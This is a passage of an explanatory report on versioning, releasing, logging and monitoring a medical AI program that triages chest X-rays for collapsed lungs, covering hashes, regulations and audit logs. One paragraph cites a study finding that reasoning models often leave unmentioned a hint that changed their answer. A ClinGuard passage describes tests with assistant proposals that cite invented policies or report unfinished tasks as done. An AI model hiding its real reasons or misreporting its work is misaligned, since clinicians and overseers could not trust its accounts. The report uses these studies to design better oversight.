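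Keeping an old threshold can also cause missed cases. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of a similar product that scores films from 0 to 100. All three ranked patients about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.78 and 0.80. But at a threshold of 40, version 6 missed 11% of tuberculosis cases and version 7 missed 33%. These percentages are imprecise because only 99 people in the study had tuberculosis, but the scores had clearly shifted, with the median across 9,912 films falling from 35 to 11.

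A scanner setting can change the program's output even when the program itself hasn't changed. X-ray machines process each image before they send it. If a technician turns up the sharpening, a fold of skin may look more like the edge of a collapsed lung, and the program's score for a collapsed lung might rise from 0.46 to 0.53, past an alarm threshold of 0.50. In breast screening, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports differences between machines. The hospital should therefore record each machine's software version and image settings as well as the program's version and settings.

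### Hashes, registries and lineage

The digital fingerprint that an installer checks is called a content hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single weight produces a different one. To identify a whole snapshot of a data set with one code, the manufacturer hashes every film and label, lists the hashes in a manifest, and hashes the manifest. Comparing two manifests shows which films differ.

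A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but it does not show that a film was labelled correctly. Someone who can replace both a file and its recorded hash can hide the change, so the manufacturer should keep the hashes in a separate, digitally signed record. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent unauthorised changes to their data, including malicious additions and deletions.

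A model registry is a database with an entry for each model version, including its hashes, test reports, approvals and status (for example candidate, released or withdrawn). Lineage links connect the entry to the training run that produced the weights, and the training run to its data and code. If a hospital finds it mislabelled 300 films, the manufacturer can follow the links from those films to every version that used them. Investigators can also trace a version's weights back to its training films, for example after version 1.1 misses a collapsed lung.

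The training software should record these links automatically. An engineer who fills them in a month later may name the wrong snapshot, and no hash will reveal the mistake, because the weights don't contain a readable list of the films used to train them.

### The record for version 1.1

The registry entry for the X-ray program's update might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| Item | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
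|---|---|---|
| Training films and labels | Snapshot D1, 60,000 films (3e91…) | Snapshot D2, which is D1 plus 9,000 films from the new type of machine (b508…) |
| Training code | Revision 212 | Revision 212 |
| Random seed | 17 | 17 |
| Weights | 9f3c… | c27a… |
| Image preparation | P1 | P1 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Libraries, operating system and drivers | Package E1 (70d4…) | Package E1 (70d4…) |
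| Processor | Graphics card type G | Graphics card type G |
| Permitted X-ray machines | List M1 | List M2, which adds the new type |
| Device identifier | Ends in 0017 | Ends in 0024 |
| Basis for release | Original 510(k) | Entry for new X-ray machines in the authorised PCCP |

The entry links to the test report. Version 1.0 is both the original and the current version here, so one comparison satisfies both parts of the first criterion.

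| Acceptance criterion | Result for version 1.1 (95% confidence interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity at most 0.05 below version 1.0 | 357 of 400, against 345 of 400 for version 1.0; difference +0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | Pass |
| Sensitivity of at least 0.80 on the new machines | 132 of 150, or 0.88 (0.82 to 0.92) | Pass |
| Specificity of at least 0.85 on the new machines | 1,080 of 1,200, or 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) | Pass |
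| Sensitivity of at least 0.80 in women and in men | 176 of 200 women (0.88) and 181 of 200 men (0.91) | Pass |

The two versions disagreed on 28 of the 400 positive films. Version 1.1 alone flagged 20 of them, and version 1.0 alone flagged 8.

The entry also shows the order of events. The developers froze the weights and threshold on 3 June 2026, and a statistician from outside their team ran the final test on 17 June. The quality manager and the manufacturer's clinical safety officer approved the release on 1 July. If the threshold were dated after the test, an inspector would want to know whether someone had adjusted it to make the model pass.

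### Quality system and software standards

The US Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, is based on ISO 13485. A device is legally adulterated if its manufacturer breaks the regulation, according to *§ 820.10 Requirements for a quality management system* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.

Clause 7.3.9 of ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to assess how a design change affects the device's function, performance, safety and intended use, and to review, verify and approve the change before putting it into effect. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must also validate the change. It has to consider products it has already delivered, which for the X-ray program means the copies of version 1.0 that hospitals still use. Clause 7.3.10 requires a design and development file. The FDA's webinar slides *Quality Management System Regulation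 (QMSR)* (2026) explain that one file can cover a whole family of devices, so versions 1.0 and 1.1 can share one.

The eCFR's *§ 820.35 Control of records* adds details that ISO 13485 does not specify. When a manufacturer investigates a complaint or must report it to the FDA, the manufacturer must record any device identifier, the nature of the complaint and any correction. Servicing records must include the date of service, who did the work and any test data.

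FDA inspectors can now read internal audits, which the old rules kept out of routine inspections, according to Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs*. If an internal audit found gaps in the model registry, the manufacturer can expect an inspector to ask what it did about them.

IEC 62304 is the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software. Clause 8, on configuration management, requires the manufacturer to identify every item it controls, including software from other companies, change an item only after approving a request, and keep each item's history. When a problem arises, clause 9 requires the manufacturer to write a report, investigate, inform those affected, make any correction through change control, and check that it worked. The manufacturer must also look for trends across reports.

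The standard (IEC, 2006) does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device is entirely software, so a manufacturer could follow it perfectly and still release a model that misses too many collapsed lungs.

Neither standard has specific requirements for weights, seeds or training data, but IEC 62304 requires control of tools, items and settings used in development that could affect the software, and this can reasonably be read to include training data. A second edition may be clearer. According to slides hosted by the software company Qualio, its first committee draft added requirements for AI planning and clarified which supporting items to control.

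In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a consultancy, reported that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on the first draft of that edition and was preparing a second draft. It expects a final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. Med Device Online's August 2026 article prematurely describes the second edition as though it already settled which evidence is acceptable. The 2006 text with its 2015 amendment is still the current standard.

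### Device identifiers

A unique device identifier has a fixed part, which identifies the version or model, and a variable part, such as a batch or serial number. The eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* (2013), which sets out the American rules, requires a new fixed part for each new version. But it defines a version as all devices whose specifications and performance stay within limits set by the company that labels them. The manufacturer therefore has some influence over whether a retrained model counts as a new version.

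European guidance allows less discretion. MDCG's *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018) calls for a new fixed part of the identifier after any change to the software's original performance, its safety or the interpretation of data, and lists modified algorithms as an example. Bug fixes and security patches generally need only a new variable part. Version 1.1 would need a new fixed part because retraining changed its performance. Under the European rules, only software that is sold on its own or is itself a device gets a separate identifier, so a model built into a CT scanner may not have one.

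An identifier doesn't include the settings a hospital has chosen. Two hospitals could run version 1.1 under the same identifier with thresholds of 0.40 and 0.55, and the program would behave quite differently in each. An investigator would need both the identifier and the site's settings.

### Releasing version 1.1

The manufacturer and hospital could release the update in these steps:

1. **Sign-off.** The quality manager confirms that the file for release has the same hash as the file in the test report.
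2. **Notice.** On 3 July the manufacturer tells every hospital what has changed, how the new version performed and which threshold it uses. Each hospital reviews its own safety case.
3. **Shadow deployment.** From 6 July version 1.1 reads the example hospital's live films, but no one treating patients sees its flags.
4. **Installation.** On 3 August, after the 30 days' notice that the PCCP requires, an installer lets the old version finish the films in its queue and then installs the new one. The installer checks the hash and runs 50 stored films whose correct scores the manufacturer has supplied.
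5. **One hospital.** Radiologists use the flags for four weeks while the hospital watches reading times and the number of unanalysed films.
6. **Wider release.** The manufacturer moves on to five hospitals with different machines and then to all 20, with a decision to continue or stop at each stage.

The stored films in step 4 catch errors that a hash cannot. The hash shows that the right file arrived, but a faulty driver could still distort every image, which would make the scores for the stored films wrong.

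Shadow deployment is good at finding large shifts in the output. If version 1.1 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, it should flag about 116 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly films, though the count would usually vary between about 96 and 136 by chance. If it flagged 170, something would be wrong. Shadow deployment is much less likely to reveal a fall in sensitivity, because the hospital sees only about 20 collapsed lungs a month.

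*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's breast screening software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services. The researchers then ran the software on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without affecting care. Despite the size of the earlier test, the threshold needed recalibrating because the live data had shifted.

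A silent run can leave some of the program's answers unchecked. In Birmingham, a different product silently read mammograms for eight months alongside the usual two human readers (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024). The human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. If only the software would have recalled a woman, she would not normally have had further tests, so nobody could tell at the time whether the software was right. This matters less for the X-ray program because a radiologist reads every film.

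### When going back is unsafe or impossible

If version 1.1 performs badly, the hospital can reinstall version 1.0, which is known as a rollback. American rules allow a version reinstalled unchanged to keep its old device identifier. The hospital has to restore the whole package, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new threshold. In the study by Codlin and colleagues, the newer version missed 10.4% of tuberculosis cases at a threshold of 0.50, while the older one missed 26.4%.

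Some changes make a rollback impossible. If version 1.1 stores its results in a new format that version 1.0 can't read, going back after a month of use could crash the program or lose that month's results. The manufacturer can prevent this by having version 1.1 write both formats for a while, or by testing a converter before release. A rollback may also bring back a security flaw that the update fixed.

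The example hospital cannot properly go back to version 1.0 for films from its new X-ray machines, because those machines are not on that version's list. It can only keep version 1.1 or switch the program off. Switching it off would leave all 20 collapsed lungs a month in the ordinary queue, causing 20 × 0.05 = 1 dangerous delay a month. If version 1.1's sensitivity had fallen to 0.70, it would miss six collapsed lungs a month, causing 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 dangerous delays a month.

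Both figures exceed the agreed limit of 0.2, but switching off a poor version would cause more than three times as many delays as keeping it. The hospital might do better to keep it for a few days while extra radiologists clear the queue. This holds only if radiologists still act on the flags and can keep up with the false alarms. The hospital should do this calculation before the release, when nobody is under pressure.

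A rollback also doesn't help patients whose films the bad version has already processed. The hospital needs a list of the films that version 1.1 didn't flag and no radiologist has read yet, so that staff can read those first.

### Hospitals on different versions and settings

During a staged release, and for longer if some hospitals decline the update, the manufacturer has to support two versions at once. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will track harmful events for each update separately. If two of 20 hospitals have version 1.1 and their complaints double, the total for all 20 rises by only 10%, which is easy to overlook.

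Each software version can be used with different settings, which multiplies the number of combinations. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis*, Lunit supplied three thresholds for one version of its software and Qure.ai supplied two for one version of its own, while CAD4TB users had to find a threshold with data from their own site. The World Health Organization's tropical disease programme recommends that a site collect these data by first screening people without the software. Codlin and colleagues point out that sites may now have to repeat this work for every new version.

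Qin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* that users should evaluate a new version as if it were a new product. That is sensible when the network has changed substantially, but excessive for an update that only makes the software faster. Users can't tell which kind of update they have received unless the manufacturer tells them.

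Retraining the weights for each hospital creates far more work. With 20 hospitals and two updates a year, the X-ray program's manufacturer would have 40 sets of weights to test, record and archive annually. A local threshold is much easier to control, though it still needs a record of who set it, when and on what data. The FDA says the labelling should include site-specific modifications.

### Deleted data and exact reproduction

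A patient may ask a manufacturer to delete an X-ray that helped to train a model, or a hospital may withdraw permission to use its X-rays. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions. But ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to keep quality records for at least the device's lifetime, and it isn't clear whether training X-rays count as quality records. The FDA asks manufacturers what criteria they will use to remove data and how they will do so consistently.

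If the manufacturer deletes the film, the snapshot no longer matches its hash. The manifest should mark the film as deleted, with the date and reason, so that nobody mistakes the gap for tampering. The weights still reflect the film slightly. The reliable way to remove its influence is to retrain without it. Methods that adjust the existing weights are faster but harder to verify. Either way, the new version has to pass the same tests as any other. Deleting a film from the test set leaves the old report intact, but nobody can repeat the test exactly.

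Even with all the data, retraining may not give identical weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel and may not use the same order each time. Over millions of training steps, the differences can grow. Fixing the random seeds doesn't prevent this. Engineers can often force a fixed order, though this slows training somewhat, and a different card or library may still give different weights.

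The manufacturer should therefore archive the weights and the software that runs them, and not rely on recreating the weights. Running archived weights is much more repeatable than training. Scores may still differ slightly between processors, but this matters only for a film whose score is almost exactly at the threshold. A realistic aim for retraining is a model whose test results fall within a range set beforehand.

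### What users know about their version

In tuberculosis screening, Fehr and colleagues found that manufacturers did not tell users what had changed in the algorithm or its data between versions, because they considered this information proprietary. Two years later, Codlin and colleagues reported that users had discovered changes affecting accuracy only through their own investigations. Few programmes can run two versions side by side, so after an update a programme might notice only that its laboratory had become busier.

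These studies concern what had changed, which a hospital may not know even if it knows its version number. Version numbers are also easy to confuse. The paper by Codlin and colleagues comparing two software versions gives the newer one as both 3.9.0.1 and 3.9.1.0, and the older one as both 3.1.0.0 and 3.2.0.0. These are probably typing errors, but a reader can't be certain which versions the researchers tested. A hospital that copies version numbers into a spreadsheet by hand will make similar mistakes, so the program should report its own version, hash and threshold automatically.

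## Recording individual decisions so that they can be reconstructed

A version record identifies the program a hospital has installed, but it does not show what the program did with a particular patient's X-ray. Suppose a patient complains in March that an X-ray showing a collapsed lung went unread for six hours one night the previous August. By then the hospital may have installed another version and changed the settings on its X-ray machines, and some of the night staff may have left. To reconstruct what happened, the hospital needs a decision record, the stored data that link one output to its input, software version, time, user and subsequent action.

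Investigators may want to know what the system did, why it produced that output, and what the clinician then did. Each answer needs different evidence. The program can log its own score and flag quite reliably. It can't log a full reason as reliably, because the score comes from millions of parameters acting together, not from a written rule that could be recorded. It usually has no access to the radiologist's actions, because radiologists read and report films in other software. A hospital may therefore have a perfect log of the program's scores but not know whether anyone saw the flags.

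### A record for one X-ray

At 02:11 on 12 August 2026, nine days after the example hospital installed version 1.1, a radiographer takes a chest film of a 34-year-old man. Information about the film arrives from several systems over two days, so the decision record consists of several log entries with the same examination number.

| Log entry | Field | Content | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
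| 8120, from the program | Patient and examination | Patient code P-7731, examination X-5512 | Leads to the patient's file without putting a name in the log |
| | Film | Hash 5d0e…, with a link to the image archive | Identifies the exact image the program received |
| | X-ray machine | Machine 2 (new type), software 4.2, sharpening level 3 | These settings can change the score |
| | Times | Taken 02:11:40, received 02:12:05, analysed 02:12:09 | Separates a delay before the analysis from one after it |
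| | Input checks | Adult, front view, standing, machine on list M2: all passed | Shows that the film was within the intended use |
| | Software | Version 1.1, device identifier ending in 0024, weights c27a…, image preparation P1, package E1 (70d4…), graphics card type G | Leads to the tests and training data, and allows someone to run the same version again |
| | Setting | Alarm threshold 0.46 | Determines which scores raise a flag |
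| | Output | Score 0.48, flagged | The program's result |
| 8121, from the queue software | Delivery | Film moved to the front of the queue at 02:12:11 | Shows that the flag had an effect |
| 8123, from the reading software | User | Radiologist R-18 opened the film at 02:20:30, with the flag visible | Shows who read the film, when, and whether the flag could have influenced the reading |
| 8124, from the reporting software | Conclusion | Report signed at 02:26:15: small collapsed lung on the left | Shows whether the radiologist agreed with the flag |
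| 8126, from the reporting software | Action | R-18 phoned emergency doctor D-42 at 02:28 | Shows whether the finding reached someone who could act on it |
| 8437, from the patient record | Outcome | A further film on 14 August confirmed the diagnosis; the patient did not need a drain | Allows a later check of both the program and the radiologist |
| Every entry | Integrity | Hash of the previous entry, own hash, and the digital signature of the software that wrote it | Makes later changes detectable |

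The score is just above the threshold. If the installer had left the threshold at 0.50, its value in version 1.0, the same film would have waited in the ordinary queue, and a log containing only "version 1.1, not flagged" would not have shown the mistake. The delivery entry is just as important, because the program may calculate a flag that the queue software never receives.

The hospital needs the same record for films that the program does not flag, because a log of alarms alone would omit every collapsed lung that the program missed.

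Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a similar record for AI assistants that arrange care, for example by finding a nursing home for a patient about to leave hospital. Separate software checks each action the assistant proposes. The record lists the evidence used, the rules that applied, the alternatives considered, the verdict and the people who confirmed it. The system also hashes the patient's data before the assistant proposes anything, so that investigators can judge the decision by the information available at the time. The hash of the film in the X-ray record has the same function, and the time stamps show that the film of 14 August was not available to R-18 on the 12th.

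### How a log reveals tampering, and what it can't prove

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. If R-18 realises the next day that the collapsed lung was on the right, the correction becomes a new entry that refers to entry 8124, and both remain readable.

A hash chain makes it possible to check that nobody has broken this rule. Each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it:

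hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Suppose R-18 had opened the film at 06:20 instead of 02:20, and someone later edited entry 8123 to hide the four-hour delay. The edited entry would produce a different hash, which would no longer match the one stored in entry 8124. To conceal the edit, they would have to recalculate entry 8124 and every later entry in the log.

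Someone with full control of the server may be able to do that. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a chain alone can't stop a privileged user from cutting off the end of the log, or from replacing both the log and the software that checks it. They therefore also require write-once storage, a read-only copy for the institution's oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside witness. If the example hospital sent its latest hash to an outside body every midnight, an administrator could secretly rewrite at most one day's entries, or about 33 films. Sending it every hour would reduce this to one or two. A blockchain, which many organisations maintain jointly, would add little within one hospital. Wu and colleagues see a use for such an arrangement only where the parties have no common authority, such as a hospital and an insurer.

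Hash chains take little computing time. In bench tests of ClinGuard, adding an entry took a median of less than 0.04 milliseconds, even when the log held 100,000 entries, and checking a chain of that length took 0.66 seconds. The X-ray program's log gains about six entries per film, so 100,000 entries would cover well over a year. The tests used one workstation and data from past or simulated patients. None of the proposed actions reached approval, partly because the data lacked required forms, so the tests produced no complete record of an approved action.

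An intact hash chain proves only that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it. The entry could still have the wrong time because the server's clock was an hour slow, or the wrong name because a colleague read the film while R-18 was logged in. The chain also cannot reveal an event that no software logged. If the network lost a film on its way to the program, the log has no entry for it and the hashes still match.

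The hospital can catch many of these errors by comparing the log with systems that other people control. If the image archive received 1,000 chest films in August and the log contains only 988, staff need to find out what happened to the other 12. They can also compare the log's times with those of the X-ray machine and the telephone system.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). For medical devices, this requirement will apply from August 2028. The manufacturer must make sure the system can log events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation.

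Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of each medical output. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Khan and Saeed read the article as also covering model versions, inputs, outputs, time stamps and overrides in medical AI. Recording these is good engineering practice, but their reading goes beyond the article's text.

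A log of error messages and daily totals would be hard to defend as compliance, because nobody could use it to find the type of film on which the program fails. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, recommends logging each inference, meaning each time the model processes an input. It notes that logging inferences serves all three of the article's purposes, for instance by revealing which inputs caused unwanted behaviour.

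Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the manufacturer to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the X-ray program stores its log on the hospital's server and the manufacturer has no access, the hospital must keep it.

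Six months is too short for many inquiries. If the patient complained in March about a night in August, a hospital that kept only the minimum would have deleted the entry in February. The hospital could still be at fault, because a period that "suits the purpose" of a diagnostic program should arguably cover the time in which patients usually discover harm. The Act leaves that judgement to the manufacturer and the hospital.

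In the United States, HIPAA, the federal law on health information, requires audit controls at most hospitals and at companies that handle patient data for them, such as a manufacturer that runs the X-ray program in its own data centre. Under the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, these organisations must record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information, review the logs regularly and give every user a unique identity.

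The HIPAA rules protect data against misuse and don't list the events to log. A hospital could meet them by recording that R-18 opened patient P-7731's file, without storing the program's score. The rules also set no retention period for the logs. FindLaw's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* reproduces the often-quoted six-year period, which covers written policies and other documentation that the rules require. Petronella Technology Group's *HIPAA Security Rule*, a security company's guide, reports that most organisations keep their logs for the same period, but gives no figures.

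American device manufacturers also have to consider 21 CFR Part 11, which sets out the criteria by which the FDA considers electronic records trustworthy (eCFR, *§ 11.1 Scope*). Part 11 covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as the approval of version 1.1 or the file on a complaint. It doesn't normally cover a hospital's log of flagged films, but it would cover a copy that the manufacturer puts in its complaint file.

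For records within its scope, section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the time of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record. According to the eCFR, a change must not obscure the earlier information, and the trail must be kept at least as long as the record. In 2003 guidance, the FDA noted manufacturers' complaints that broad readings of Part 11 were costly and held back new technology. The agency responded by interpreting the scope narrowly and saying that it would not normally enforce some requirements, including those on audit trails. Manufacturers must still follow the underlying rules that require the records.

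| Rule | Who must comply | What they must keep or provide | Minimum period | Expressly requires a record of each output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Manufacturer | A system able to log relevant events | The system's lifetime | No |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Manufacturer | Logs under its control | Six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Logs under its control | Six months | No |
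| HIPAA audit controls | Most US hospitals, and companies that handle patient data for them | Records of activity in systems with electronic health information | None for the logs; six years for required documentation | No |
| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Those who keep electronic records under FDA rules | Audit trails for those records | As long as the record itself | No |
| ISO 13485, now part of the US quality rules | Manufacturer | Quality records | The device's lifetime, and at least two years from release | No |
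| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 10(8) | Manufacturer | Technical documentation and certificates | Ten years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 for implants | No |

The long periods in the last two rows apply to evidence about the product, not about individual patients. A European manufacturer may therefore have to keep version 1.1's test report for ten years, while the log of what version 1.1 did on 12 August could be deleted after six months. Laws on medical records usually require the hospital to keep the radiologist's report for years, but national law and local policy may determine whether the program's score is part of the medical record. The hospital should settle this in its policy and in its contract with the manufacturer before it installs the program.

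### A standard for AI logs

Manufacturers that want more detail than Article 12 provides will eventually be able to use ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard with requirements for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft. In November, *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still listed it as unfinished. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned date for its publication as a European standard.

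A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect the international one to the AI Act. Once such a standard is final and the EU has formally recognised it, manufacturers that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is open for comments and may still change. It has separate clauses on events that point to hazards, events that suggest a substantial modification, and events that deployers need for monitoring. It also covers storage, privacy and the protection of logs, and expects manufacturers to keep reassessing which events they log.

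The draft applies to every sector. It explains how a manufacturer should decide what to log, so the X-ray program's manufacturer would still have to work out that sharpening levels matter.

### Moving the record between hospital systems

The sample record draws on the program, the queue, the reading software, the reporting software and the patient record, which may come from five different companies. Health data standards let these systems exchange the information in a common form.

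DICOM, the standard for medical images, has fields for identifying an algorithm by name, version, source and parameters. The X-ray program could use them to store "version 1.1, threshold 0.46" with its result in the image archive. If the manufacturer fills in only the name, as the standard permits in some cases, the result remains readable but nobody can tell which version produced it.

FHIR, a standard for exchanging patient data, divides them into units called resources. Two of these are particularly useful here:

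- **AuditEvent** records that something happened: who did it, when, to which data, and whether it succeeded. It suits the entry showing that R-18 opened the film.
- **Provenance** records where a piece of data came from. It can link the program's result to the film, to the software that analysed it and to the people involved.

The score itself would normally go in a FHIR Observation or a DICOM report rather than in either of these resources. An investigator therefore has to follow links between several resources, and a single missing examination number can make it impossible to connect them.

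IHE publishes instructions, called profiles, for using such standards together, and some of them cover audit logs. Its Audit Trail and Node Authentication profile describes how different systems send security events to a central store, and Basic Audit Log Patterns shows how to express common events as AuditEvents. Standardized Operational Log of Events, a radiology profile, covers workflow steps such as the end of an examination or the opening of a study. With these profiles, a hospital could assemble most of the sample record without inventing its own format.

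Overrides and outcomes are the hardest parts to record. Many alert systems have a button for dismissing an alert, but a radiologist who disagrees with a triage flag writes a normal report. The disagreement appears only in a sentence such as "no pneumothorax", which someone must later compare with the flag. Wu and colleagues observe that human review often leaves no structured reason for the decision. Outcomes are even harder to record than overrides, since the confirming scan may take place days later or at another hospital.

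Access to the patient record is another obstacle. According to Wu and colleagues, suppliers of electronic records have broadly standardised how other programs read data but tightly restrict how they write it, so the X-ray program may be able to look up the outcome but not add its own score to the patient's file. The hospital could instead keep the links in a separate store that it controls. At a minimum, each entry needs the same examination number and a time from the same clock, because staff can add the comparison with the radiologist's report later but can't recover a link that no system recorded.

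### Explanations as evidence

Many imaging products display a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output most. If the map for the 12 August film highlights the edge of the left lung, a stored copy is only weak evidence of why the model flagged the film, because a map can look convincing without reflecting the model's actual computation.

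Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers to test whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. A faithful map should change completely, since the random numbers erase that learning. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before, so they mostly traced edges in the image.

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency-map methods on chest X-rays, including some that showed a collapsed lung. They checked whether the maps found the abnormality, changed when the model's parameters were randomized, and stayed similar when the model was retrained. Every method failed at least one test. On a scale where 1 means a map picks out the collapsed lung perfectly, the eight methods scored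 between 0.02 and 0.22, while a network trained specifically to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.40.

A map that misses the collapsed lung may still be faithful, because the model may have used something else, such as a chest drain that a doctor had already inserted. But an investigator usually can't tell from a single map whether the model relied on the wrong feature or the map misrepresents what the model used.

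Written reasons have a similar problem. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions for language models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These are early 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but an investigator would still need a way to confirm the stated reason in the particular case. A record should therefore store the written reasoning as part of the output, since the clinician may have relied on it, but label it as text the model generated and not as the cause of the result.

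ClinGuard follows a similar rule for actions, treating an assistant's text as an explanation and never as proof that a task is complete. In the bench tests, Wu and colleagues altered proposals in five ways, including citing an invented policy and reporting a half-finished task as done. The checks caught four of the five kinds of fault in at least 99% of cases with simulated patients. The researchers derived these faults from the checks, so the result shows that the checks work as designed, but it doesn't show whether they would catch the mistakes an assistant makes in a real hospital.

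Replaying the same version on the stored film is often better evidence than any explanation. An engineer loads version 1.1 with its original package and settings, runs it on the film with hash 5d0e… and compares the new score with the logged 0.48. If they match within the expected rounding error, the logged score is very probably what this version produces on this film. If the replay gives 0.31, something is wrong with the log, the stored film or the software that ran that night. Replay tests whether an entry was true when the program wrote it, which the hash chain can't do.

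The engineer can then change one thing at a time. Suppose the score falls to 0.41 when the film is processed with less sharpening, and to 0.12 when the edge of the left lung is covered. The first result would show that the flag depended on the machine's setting, and the second that the model relied on the area where the radiologist saw the collapsed lung. The second result needs some caution, because covering part of a film produces an image unlike any in the training data. Still, both tests use the model that ran that night, and another team can repeat them.

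To replay a decision, the hospital needs the film exactly as the program received it, but some archives store a compressed or reprocessed copy that would no longer match the hash. The manufacturer needs an archived copy of the old version and a machine that can run it. Replay can't reconstruct the conditions R-18 worked under, such as how many other films were waiting or whether the flag was easy to see.

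### Privacy, cost, surveillance and liability

A detailed log gathers health data and staff behaviour in one place, which makes it attractive to intruders and to curious employees. The sample record uses codes instead of names, and the hospital can keep the key to those codes in another system with stricter access. The hospital should also record who reads the log.

A hospital can use append-only storage and still honour a patient's right to have data erased if it keeps the personal details outside the chain and stores only their hash in it. The chain still verifies after the hospital deletes the details. The hospital must add a random secret number to the details before hashing them, and delete that number along with the details. Otherwise someone could recover the details by trying every possible combination of patient code and score until one gave the stored hash.

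Storage costs little for this program. If each record takes 10 kilobytes, 12,000 films a year need 120 megabytes. Storing a second copy of each film, at about 15 megabytes uncompressed, would take 180 gigabytes a year, but the hospital already archives the films, so the record needs only a link and a hash. Storage is a bigger problem for a device that analyses a continuous signal, such as a heart monitor that produces an output every second. Its manufacturer might keep the full signal only around alarms, plus a random sample from the remaining time so that investigators can also find missed events.

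The log shows, to the second, how long R-18 looked at each film and how often R-18 disagreed with the program. A manager could use it to rank radiologists, but that would be unfair because they read different films at different hours. It would also damage the data, because a radiologist who expects to be judged on disagreements may start to agree with doubtful flags. The names can't be removed altogether, since an inquiry may need to interview the person who read the film. A reasonable compromise is to use grouped figures for routine monitoring and allow access to individual names only for a stated investigation, with approval from two people.

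The AI Act gives staff limited protection. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system to which those workers will be subject. It is debatable whether a radiologist is "subject to" a program that sorts films, but a hospital that intends to analyse reading times should tell its radiologists anyway.

Some hospitals and manufacturers may prefer a thin log because a full one could help a patient to sue them, as a record of a flag ignored for five hours certainly would. But the log for 12 August would help the hospital, because it shows that a radiologist opened the film within nine minutes. Without it, the hospital would have to rely on people's memories. A missing log can also count against a manufacturer. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December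 2026, allows a court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

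## Monitoring performance after release

The hospital can also use its log of individual decisions to count how many collapsed lungs version 1.1 of the X-ray program flagged over several months and how many it missed. Comparing these counts with the manufacturer's test results shows whether the program still performs as well as it did in those tests.

### What can drift

Drift can affect three things, and each shows up in a different signal:

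- **The inputs.** A new machine or a new group of patients changes what the films look like. The hospital can detect this from the films alone, by comparing recent ones with a reference set.
- **How common the disease is.** If the hospital opens a chest surgery unit, it might see 40 collapsed lungs among its 1,000 monthly films instead of 20. Even if sensitivity and specificity both stay at 0.90, the share of flags that are correct rises from 16% (18 of 116) to 27% (36 of 132). The signal is the share of films on which radiologists report a collapsed lung.
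- **The relation between input and outcome.** Suppose radiologists adopt a guideline that tells them to report very small collapsed lungs they used to ignore. The films look the same as before, but the correct answer for some of them has changed. The hospital can detect this only by comparing the program's outputs with the diagnoses.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses flu as an example of a change in frequency. A cough is more likely to mean flu in winter than in summer, although people with flu cough about as often in both seasons. In practice, several of these changes may occur together.

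### Measuring a shift in the inputs

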